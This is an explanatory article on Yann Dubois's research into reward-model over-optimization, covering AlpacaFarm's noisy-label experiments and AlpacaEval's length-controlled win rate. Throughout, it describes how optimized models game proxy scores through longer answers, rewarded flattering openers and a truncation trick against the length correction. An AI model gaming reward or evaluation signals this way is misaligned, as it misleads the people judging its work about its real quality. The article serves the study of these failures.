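# Yann Dubois on why reward and evaluation signals get gamed

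## Dubois's work and the signals that models are trained and judged by

Yann Dubois is a machine-learning researcher who, as of May 2026, co-leads the Post-training Frontiers team at OpenAI. Post-training turns a language model, which has learned to predict text from the internet, into an assistant that answers what people ask. He came to OpenAI from Stanford, where he did his doctorate and helped build open tools for training and comparing such assistants. Much of that work ran into the problem that nobody can measure the quality of an answer directly. Developers instead train and judge their models on a measurable proxy, such as a score or a percentage of wins, and a model can do better on the proxy without giving better answers. Dubois wrote the papers on this with others, and he gives his own opinions in lectures and in an interview with the podcaster Matt Turck.

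thetranscriptdesk, in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, transcribed that interview. Dubois studied biomedical engineering in Switzerland and turned to language after meeting Word2vec, an algorithm that places words with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space. In 2017 he thought, mistakenly as he now says, that English was more or less solved, so he went to the company Grab in Singapore and built language tools for Khmer, Thai, Vietnamese and others. Stanford came later.

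Dubois had not yet joined OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared. The company's blog post mentioned reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and an algorithm strengthens whatever earns a reward. He at first thought he could get the same results without it. He found the method "overcomplicated", and counts himself among the academics who used to consider reinforcement learning too finicky to be practical. He has since changed his mind. He says it started to work once models were large enough to know a great deal about the world before this training began.

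For Stanford Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), with Dubois among the five lead authors, trained a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta to imitate 52,000 example answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the examples from a seed set of 175 that people had written. The data cost less than $500 and the training run less than $100. The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. That was a surprisingly good result for so small a model, though it rested on the opinions of five people and fewer than two hundred comparisons.

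Improving a model week by week requires far more comparisons than that, and Dubois's next projects aimed to get them cheaply. AlpacaFarm (2023) is a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators, and it reproduced the problems caused by optimizing a learned reward too hard. AlpacaEval began as an internal evaluation for Alpaca and became a public leaderboard, where longer answers turned out to score better. At OpenAI, his first project was on data and evaluations, which he chose because he thought the area got too little attention.

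### Why an open-ended answer needs a proxy

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a request for a website or for advice on nicer handwriting has no answer key. In his lecture slides *Scalable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Dubois (2024) describes the difficulty of grading the responses as "answers not enumerable" and "continuum of quality", meaning that there are too many acceptable answers to list and they differ by degrees.

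An older remedy was to have a person write one reference answer and count how many words the model's answer shares with it. In *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, slides for a Stanford course, Dubois gives an example in which this method scores a wrong answer above a right one. The question is whether a student is enjoying the lectures, and the reference answer is "Heck yes!" By word overlap, "Heck no!" scores 0.67 and "Yup." scores zero.

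Human readers would not make that mistake, but they are slow and cost money. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour. Labelling their training comparisons was a one-time cost of $3,000, and evaluating each model on their 805 test instructions cost another $242. A developer trying out dozens of variants would quickly spend a research budget, and reinforcement learning needs a judgment on each of the many thousands of answers generated during training.

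So developers use substitutes. During training, the usual one is a reward model, which is trained on preference comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. For evaluation, it is often an LLM judge, a language model asked to pick the better of two answers or grade a single one. According to Dubois's slides, an AlpacaEval run with an LLM judge takes under three minutes and costs less than $10.

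### One comparison, from label to training

In a 2024 guest lecture at Stanford, transcribed in Coconote's *Understanding Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Dubois discusses two answers that a model wrote to the prompt "tell me about self-driving cars". Both describe vehicles that sense their surroundings. He tells the class that it is hard to say at a glance which is better, and that most people will choose the second because it is longer.

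An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_0$ and $y_1$, and chooses one. The label $z$ is 1 if the annotator chooses $y_1$ and 0 if they choose $y_0$. The annotator provides only this label, not the reasons for the choice or whether it was close.

The next step is to fit a reward model, written $\hat R_\phi(x,y)$, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The subscript $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, links these scores to the labels:

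$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)=\frac{\exp \hat R_\phi(x,y_1)}{\exp \hat R_\phi(x,y_0)+\exp \hat R_\phi(x,y_1)}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that an annotator prefers the second answer, and $\exp$ is the exponential function, which makes every score positive so that the fraction works as a probability. $P$ depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the second answer scores 1 point higher, and 88% when it scores 2 points higher.

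Training adjusts $\phi$ to maximize the probability of the labels people gave. Suppose the reward model scores the longer answer at 1 and the shorter at 0, which means a predicted 73% chance that the annotator picks the longer one. If the annotator does, training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks the shorter one, training narrows the gap, and the correction is nearly three times as strong. After thousands of corrections, the scores reflect whatever annotators regularly prefer, whether that is accuracy or length.

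Dubois explains in the Coconote transcript that the score, unlike the raw label, is continuous, so it carries some information about how much better one answer is than another. The score can also be computed for answers that no person has read, which makes it possible to optimise a model against it.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest way to optimize a reward model's score. The model writes $n$ separate answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. The model's weights never change, so all the extra computation happens when the model is used. A larger $n$ optimizes the score more strongly, and AlpacaFarm's default was 1,024.

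Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, changes the model itself. It is the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind the original ChatGPT, and together with the steps above it makes up RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback: training a language model to score highly on a reward model fitted to human preferences. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues give the quantity that PPO maximises, which comes to

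$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\hat R_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,k(x,y)\big],\qquad k(x,y)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from a pool and over the answers $y$ that the model in training, $p_\theta$, writes to them, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. The starting model, $p_{\text{SFT}}$, comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation stage that produced Alpaca. The first term in the brackets is the reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the penalty, $k$ grows as an answer becomes more likely than it was under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Averaged over answers, $k$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the second term is called the KL penalty.

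AlpacaFarm used $\beta=0.02$ when training on human labels. At that value, an answer that has become about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start ($k=10$) loses 0.2 from its reward. Dubois told the Stanford class that the penalty is there because the reward model may be an imperfect copy of human preferences, and nobody should maximise an imperfect copy "to essentially infinity".

How much protection the KL penalty gives is less clear. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a large reward model so that they could measure "true" quality at will. In their setup, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not improve quality for a given amount of drift from the starting model. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

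By May 2026, Dubois saw open-source developers converging on GRPO in place of PPO. GRPO is a simpler method that samples many answers and reinforces the ones that turn out correct. A faulty reward does the same kind of damage with GRPO as with PPO.

### The same comparison as an exam mark

Evaluation can reuse the whole arrangement with one change. One of the two answers now comes from the model under test, $m$, and the other from a fixed baseline model, $b$. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the tested model's answer is preferred. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define it, in slightly different notation, as

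$$\text{winrate}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[f(y_m,y_b,x)\right]$$

where $y_m$ and $y_b$ are the two models' answers to prompt $x$ and $f$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that $y_m$ is better. If the judge returns 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 on four prompts, the win rate is 65%. AlpacaEval averages over 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge in the 2024 version. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 65% into 35%.

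Researchers usually check a judge like this against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because, although it is the largest public source of human judgements, internet users may also reward surface features over things that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy.

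Using the same kind of comparison for training and testing is convenient but also a weakness. If the annotators behind a reward model prefer bulleted lists, the trained model will write more of them, and a judge with the same preference will count that as an improvement.

### Goodhart's law and two kinds of error

Gao and colleagues quote the standard wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the idea to a 1984 work by the British economist Charles Goodhart. Over-optimization is the severe case, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it similarly and calls it an extreme form of the law.

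Dubois describes Goodhart's law but doesn't seem to use the name. It appears nowhere in the 2026 interview or in either set of slides, and AlpacaFarm's reference list includes Gao, Schulman and Hilton but nothing by Goodhart. His terms are "over-optimization", "spurious correlations", "shortcuts" and "gameability". In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues describe the law in statistical terms. A feature such as length predicts human preference at first, but may predict it less well once model builders start to optimise against the metric.

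The law does not explain why a proxy fails, and there are at least two different reasons. One is random error in the labels. If answer A is better than answer B but annotators choose wrongly one time in four, about 75 out of 100 labels will favour A. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score gap of 1.1, which is smaller than it should be but still favours A. More labels help, because a majority vote of three annotators is right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for one annotator.

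Random error does more harm once someone selects answers for high scores, because the top-scoring answers are partly lucky. Suppose true quality and the error in the score are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better in quality. One that scores 6 points above average is 3 points better, so quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which implies that well-behaved independent noise makes the proxy overestimate quality but cannot by itself make quality fall. Quality did fall in their experiments, so there must have been another cause, either worse-behaved noise or a different kind of failure.

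Fitting the reward model is one plausible source of exploitable errors. A reward model trained on a limited number of noisy labels learns particular errors and repeats them whenever it scores the same answer. Random errors by annotators can thus become consistent errors in the score, which best-of-$n$ or PPO can exploit.

The other reason is a systematic taste for some feature. Imagine a judge that sees true quality perfectly but adds two points for every hundred words beyond the first hundred:

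| Length of answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5 | 5 |
| 200 words | 6 | 8 |
| 300 words | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 400 words | 4 | 10 |

Up to 200 words, the judge's scores track quality reasonably well because the extra detail improves the answer. Beyond that, each addition raises the score even though it makes the answer worse. Averaging the scores of ten judges with the same taste doesn't help, because they all give the 400-word answer a 10.

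In practice, judgments contain both bias and variance, and the mix depends on who is judging. Dubois told the Stanford class that human annotators agree only about 66% of the time on a two-way choice, and that he and his co-authors did barely better after about three hours of discussing how to label. According to Coconote's transcript, language models are perhaps a little more biased than people but have far less variance.

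## 2023: over-optimised reward models in AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm builds on the 2022 experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human annotators. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimized answers against these smaller models while tracking the gold score.

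The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, this curve fitted well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from it, which grows with $n$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it as $d$ grows. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it still fit the data up to $n=60{,}000$. Bigger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance.

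The gold model's labels were consistent because the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as better, whereas people often contradict themselves and each other. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and his co-authors looked for the same rise and fall with paid annotators and with a cheap simulation of them.

### An annotator that makes mistakes on purpose

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, the Meta model from which Alpaca was built, on 10,000 example answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and annotators compared them. A further 20,000 instructions, without labels, were used to train the model with PPO.

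For the human version, 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took a 25-question test, and the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. For the simulated version, they wrote prompts for 13 annotators, five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. They told one of the GPT-4 annotators to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones.

The researchers then flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, half of which came out wrong. This also halved the cost to $6 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. They graded finished models with the same 13 annotators, but without the flips.

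Dubois and colleagues added errors to the simulated labels because GPT-4 was far too consistent to imitate human annotators. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). But its variance, which they define as how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others by the same kind of annotator, was only 0.1, compared with 0.35 for humans. The pool of 13 reached 0.26, and flipping some labels raised that to 0.43, so the training simulator was somewhat more erratic than the people it imitated.

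The simulator worked well for choosing between training methods. Across the methods and existing models that Dubois and colleagues compared, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when counting only the models they had trained themselves.

### Where the win rate turns

The central experiment compares labels from the crowdworkers, the noisy simulator and the single GPT-4 prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it harder and harder, with more PPO steps or a larger $n$ in best-of-$n$. They also tried expert iteration, which fine-tunes the language model on its own best-of-$n$ answers. At each stage they recorded the average reward and the win rate against text-davinci-003.

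With human labels, the win rate rose with the reward up to a point, then fell as the reward kept climbing. The same happened with labels from the noisy simulator. With the GPT-4 labels, the win rate did not decline.

A researcher with only the GPT-4 results would have drawn the wrong conclusions. On human labels and in the noisy simulator, the best PPO model came after only 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the best $n$ was about 16, far below the default of 1,024. Best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO with GPT-4 labels, but the human results strongly contradicted this.

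For best-of-$n$ on human labels, one published table gives best-of-1,024 a human win rate of 50.7%, and another gives best-of-16 a rate of 51%. Either the decline from $n=16$ to $n=1{,}024$ was too small to see, or the tables list the same run under two names.

In the human experiment, the same pool of crowdworkers supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a shared bias toward long answers would have kept the win rate up. The win rate fell, so the reward model must have been rewarding things the crowdworkers did not like.

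The GPT-4 experiment is harder to interpret for the same reason. GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, and people did not grade those models at every stage. A model's scores from GPT-4 could have risen while its outputs got worse for human readers, and the plot would not have shown it.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that the decline was partly due to inconsistent labels, which make the reward model worse. They tested this with best-of-$n$ by separately adding two sources of inconsistency, varied annotators and flipped labels. Without flipped labels, neither the single GPT-4 prompt nor the pool of 13 annotators produced a decline. With them, over-optimization was strongest for the pool and also seemed to appear for GPT-4 alone. The flipped labels therefore caused most of the effect, and the variety of annotators added to it.

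AlpacaFarm also tested four flip rates: 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Over-optimization generally increased with the flip rate, and the simulator uses 25% because that was the lowest rate at which over-optimization appeared. The simulator's curve therefore resembles the human one partly by design, so the comparison of flip rates is better evidence about the cause than the resemblance.

### How a wrong label becomes a high score

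Random flips do not favour either answer. Suppose annotators would choose one answer with probability $p$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels gets flipped. The label then favours that answer with probability

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

At $\varepsilon=0.25$, a 90% preference becomes 70% and a 60% preference becomes 55%. The preferred output is still chosen more than half the time, so enough labels would still show which one it is.

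But labels are limited. A 25% flip rate halves every preference's distance from 50%, and detecting a margin half the size takes about four times as many labels. For preferences near 50%, 10,000 pairs with flips are about as informative as 2,500 without.

Flipped labels are most likely to mislead a reward model about rare features. Suppose answers that open by flattering the user are slightly worse, so annotators choose them 30% of the time, and only 12 training pairs contain one. Without flips, the chance that the labels favour the flattering answer in at least 9 of the 12 pairs is 0.17%. With flips, annotators appear to choose flattery 40% of the time, and the chance rises to 1.5%. A reward model can pick up on thousands of such features, and the labels will favour some of them by luck. The model then gives a high score to every answer with one of those features, even on prompts it has never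 seen.

Optimization finds these mistakes. Say that one answer in 200 has the lucky feature, that these answers are of average quality, and that the reward model puts them above everything else while ranking all other answers perfectly. Quality is normally distributed, and an average answer counts as zero:

| Answers sampled | Chance that at least one has the feature | Average quality of the chosen answer |
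|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 128 | 47% | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | 99% | 0.0 |

As the pool grows, quality improves at first because a larger pool contains better answers. Once the pool is large enough, it usually also contains a flattering answer, which always gets the highest score. PPO leads to the same result by making the high-scoring feature more common with every step. These invented numbers depend on the reward model being badly wrong about a few answers.

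In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-$n$ either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once.

Some of the best evidence that noise works this way comes from training several reward models on the same labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used AlpacaFarm's human-trained reward model as their gold standard. They trained groups of five small reward models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the five models' scores differed much more from the outset. Best-of-$n$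 still over-optimized against the average of the five scores but not against the lowest, presumably because all five models rarely overrate the same answer.

### A realistic simulator is a bad teacher

The noisy simulator imitated the problems of human feedback, so its labels were poor for training. Dubois and colleagues had people compare several models with text-davinci-003. The model trained with PPO on human labels won 55% of the time, and the one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50%. The starting model, which had no preference training, won 44%. The model trained with PPO on the noisy simulator's labels won 43%, which is indistinguishable from the starting model's result given a margin of error of nearly two points.

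With simulated graders, that last kind of training had raised the proxy score from 37% for the starting model to 47% for PPO. But human readers noticed no improvement, even though the researchers had picked the model from near the peak.

Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A researcher needs a simulator with human-like inconsistency to find out which training method will work on human labels, but a single consistent annotator is better for training a model that people will use. The 50% from GPT-4 labels also shows that the missing decline in that experiment was not purely due to GPT-4 evaluating a model trained on its own labels, at least after the 30 PPO steps this model received.

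### Longer answers, and whether they were better

Human annotators chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. Simulated annotators did so 64% and 63% of the time. The human annotators may have had good reasons for these preferences, since a longer answer often contains more of what was requested.

Models optimized for these preferences wrote longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Best-of-4 raised the average to 479, best-of-16 to 565 and best-of-128 to 680. PPO on human labels reached 683 characters after 40 steps.

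After that, the PPO answers got shorter again, falling to 624 characters at 80 steps and 496 at 200, so growing length alone can't explain the late decline in quality. The shortening may even have reduced the model's wins, since the annotators liked longer answers. The reward score was still rising, so the model must have been exploiting something other than length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar evidence from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting the training objective for length did not relieve over-optimization in these methods and may have made it worse.

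Length helps explain AlpacaFarm's most flattering result, in which human annotators gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO model a win rate of 55% and ChatGPT 53%. ChatGPT had been told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so that they would fit into the simulated annotators' prompts. Its answers averaged 333 characters, about half the length of the PPO model's. The AlpacaFarm simulator gave this restricted ChatGPT a win rate of 61%. Without the limit, and with slightly different simulated judges, ChatGPT scored 89% and the PPO model 44%.

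Dubois and colleagues did not think their training had clearly made the models more truthful. One of their examples is the question "Who made Berlin?" The starting model answered in one sentence that the German people did. The model trained on human labels wrote a confident paragraph that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, the city's mayor. The model trained in simulation wrote an even longer history, which claimed that Roman conquerors renamed the place "Berlinium". Crowdworkers had instructions to consider accuracy, but checking a paragraph of history takes much longer than noticing that it is detailed.

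### Is noise really the cause?

AlpacaFarm's evidence for the noise explanation is suggestive but narrow. Every model the researchers trained started from LLaMA 7B, and the instructions were simple requests with no follow-up. They varied the flip rate only for best-of-$n$ and only with simulated graders, so nobody has shown in this setting that cleaner human labels would have prevented the decline. The number of human annotators is also uncertain, because the paper gives 16 where it describes the method and 13 where it discusses limitations. The 13 may be a slip, since it is also the number of simulated annotators.

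A bigger difficulty is that Gao and colleagues had already found over-optimization without any label noise. They mainly blamed answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, such as answers far longer than the ones that taught it to reward length. So noise can't be necessary for over-optimization, and AlpacaFarm may have shown no decline with 0% and 17.5% of labels flipped only because the turning point lay beyond the range the researchers tried.

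Khalaf and colleagues tested this more directly. Like Coste and colleagues, they treated AlpacaFarm's human-trained reward model as the truth. They trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its preferences, with either correct labels or 25% of the labels wrong, and had each one choose among up to 12,600 answers per prompt. Over-optimization sometimes appeared even with correct labels. It was more pronounced with noisy labels and more apparent with less training data. This fits a weaker version of the AlpacaFarm claim, in which noise worsens over-optimization that can occur without it.

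Other work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the weaker version. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluators found that ordinary PPO had improved a model by step 79 but made it much worse by step 158. Adding errors to 15% of the labels lowered the gold score of every algorithm tested.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how much true quality a given number of comparisons can buy. Its answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

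$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the model may drift from its starting point, measured as KL divergence. Drifting further than $\log M$ brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimization. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The same law held when 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, although the fit was a little looser. In this account, noisy labels mean that a developer needs more data, but there is no special noise level at which over-optimization begins.

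Real noise is also less evenly spread than AlpacaFarm's random label flips, which were equally likely to affect easy and hard comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are wrong, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. *CleanRM* (2026) similarly argues that people can easily reject an answer that ignores an explicit instruction, but differ when they have to weigh practical help against empathy. A reward model trained on such data will be least reliable on the questions that most need good judgement.

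There is some disagreement about whether random errors are the main concern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks often cope with random errors, whereas a bias that pushes many annotators in the same direction passes into the reward model, and optimization makes it more visible. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models held up fairly well after half of their training labels became arbitrary, a setup close to AlpacaFarm's. They still scored 0.757 on one standard benchmark and 0.629 on another, where chance is 0.5. Systematic shifts in the labels barely affected the scores.

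However, benchmarks of this kind test a reward model on ordinary pairs of answers, while optimization selects unusual ones. The hypothetical reward model that overrates flattery would rank more than 99% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-1,024 sampling would still select flattering answers over better ones.

Faulty labels alone probably don't explain over-optimization, because training a reward model to correct known faults did not prevent it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes how researchers collected the tricks a model had used to raise its reward, together with answers that showed them, and trained a new reward model on this material. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons. When the researchers optimized against it, scores on a separate evaluation again rose and then fell while the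 reward kept climbing, and most of the tricks were new.

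## 2023 to 2024: AlpacaEval, answer length and the attempt to correct for it

To track their progress on Alpaca and AlpacaFarm, Dubois and his co-authors collected 805 instructions resembling what people typed into Alpaca's public demo, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with text-davinci-003's. In May 2023 they released this internal tool as AlpacaEval, with a public leaderboard. Anyone could add a model by submitting its answers and scores. The maintainers offered to rerun only models in the top five because they lacked the resources to check the rest. By September 2024, according to Dubois's slides, the leaderboard had about 200 models.

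To choose a judge, the team had four people label each of about 650 comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 69% of the time, compared with 66% for a single human. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed 62% of the time, while random guessing would agree about 50% of the time.

The team knew about this preference, which the AlpacaFarm crowdworkers shared. They shuffled the order of the two answers so that the judge could not favour whichever came first, and reworded its prompt to reduce its bias towards longer answers. They made no other corrections for length or style, because people seemed to have similar biases.

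They were not fully convinced by that argument themselves. An early version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard page carried a warning that it was unclear whether wordier answers were more useful. In the documentation, the maintainers suspected that the human preference for length came from how they had collected the labels. They also advised against using AlpacaEval to decide whether to release a model, because its instructions were simple, its judge might favor style over factual accuracy, and it did not measure safety.

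### When a shared bias stops being harmless

A language model judge that favors longer answers about as much as people do will rank models sensibly as long as nobody optimizes them for its scores. Dubois explained the problem to his Stanford class in a lecture transcribed by Coconote. If he asks a simple question and gets five pages back, he will eventually dislike the answer, but a language model biased toward length will keep favoring longer ones.

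In his 2024 slides, Dubois reports that the judge chose the longer answer 74% of the time and writes that top models "started (over)optimizing for length". The slides don't show that developers did this on purpose. Preference training had already made answers longer in AlpacaFarm, which had no leaderboard.

Dubois and colleagues measured how easy the exploit was by adding one sentence to a model's prompt, telling it to be brief or verbose. They call a metric length gameable if this changes the model's score a lot. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline in AlpacaEval 2.0, released in January 2024, so its own score was normally 50%. It scored 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while still including everything necessary. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when told to be verbose, passing the original GPT-4 at 23.6%.

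### Estimating the score at equal length

In March 2024 the team changed the leaderboard's default score to an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They assume that a model affects the judge's choice in two ways, directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length. Statisticians call the first effect, with length held fixed, a controlled direct effect.

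Rewriting every answer to the right length would be expensive and would change more than length. Instead, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to judgments that the leaderboard already had. For each prompt $x$, it predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers the tested model $m$ to the baseline $b$:

$$q=\operatorname{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh(d_x/s)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

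The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number $t$ into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does with the gap between two rewards. The Greek letters here are fitted numbers, not the neural-network weights that $\theta$ and $\phi$ stood for earlier.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $d_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ describes how strongly the judge's choices depend on length for this pair. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the $\psi$ values let difficulty affect the two models differently. For instance, a baseline that is unusually good at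 code will be harder to beat on coding prompts.

Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4, and its answer is one standard deviation longer. If $\phi_{m,b}=1$, the length term is $\tanh(1)=0.76$. On a prompt where the instruction term is zero, the sum is 0.36, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the weaker model was winning because of its length. Doubling the extra length would raise its chance only to 64%.

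The length-controlled win rate applies the same deletion to every prompt and averages the results:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

With this correction, as with the ordinary win rate, a model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models changes a score of x% to (100 − x)%. Dividing scores by answer length would generally break both properties.

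The team estimated each prompt's difficulty once, using all the models. They then fitted the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a new model cannot change the scores already on the leaderboard.

### How well the correction worked

Under the new score, GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 41.9% when prompted to be concise to 51.6% when prompted to be verbose. Across the tested models, the standard deviation over the three prompting styles fell from about 25% to 10% of the score.

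Longer answers kept some of their advantage after the correction. Claude 2.1 still gained five points from being verbose, and GPT-4 Turbo still lost eight from being concise, possibly because the more detailed answers were better. The regression can also miss the effect of length, because it estimates that effect from differences between one model's answers. If a model's answers are all longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the regression can't separate the effect of their length from the model's quality.

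Dubois and colleagues also checked the new ranking against Chatbot Arena. For the 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Their bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A correlation of 0.94 left little room for improvement, and 38 models is a small sample for measuring it.

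The team compared the correction with two simpler ones. A length-balanced score averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer was longer and one for prompts where it was shorter. A length-normalized score divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Score | Length gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
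|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |

Length control scored best on the first two measures, though normalization did nearly as well and was harder to game by truncating answers. The main reasons for choosing length control were that it estimates a well-defined quantity and that people can read the result as a win rate.

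Proprietary models with short answers gained the most on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models that had been through preference training dropped. Snorkel's version of Mistral, which averaged 2,616 characters and also used best-of-16 sampling, fell eight places as its score went from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues say only that this is consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

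### Truncated answers and judges that like their own

A correction for length creates an incentive to shorten answers selectively. The team tested this by taking GPT-4's answers, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting the rest to a few characters. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%. But because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

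To counter this, they penalized large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, a standard technique called regularization. The regression then attributes results to the model first and uses length only to explain what remains. This cut the cheating score to 12.2% and did not noticeably change the scores of legitimate entries. Cheating still helped, since 12.2% is more than three times the uncorrected score.

A judge may also favour its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each rank the same five models, and all three produced the same order. Claude ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral ranked both other judges above itself. The scores did differ, however, and Mistral Large got 45.5% from itself but 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo. Part of that gap is leniency, because Mistral also gave the other challengers higher scores than GPT-4 Turbo did. Since the five models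 differed a lot in quality, a fairly large bias could have left their order unchanged.

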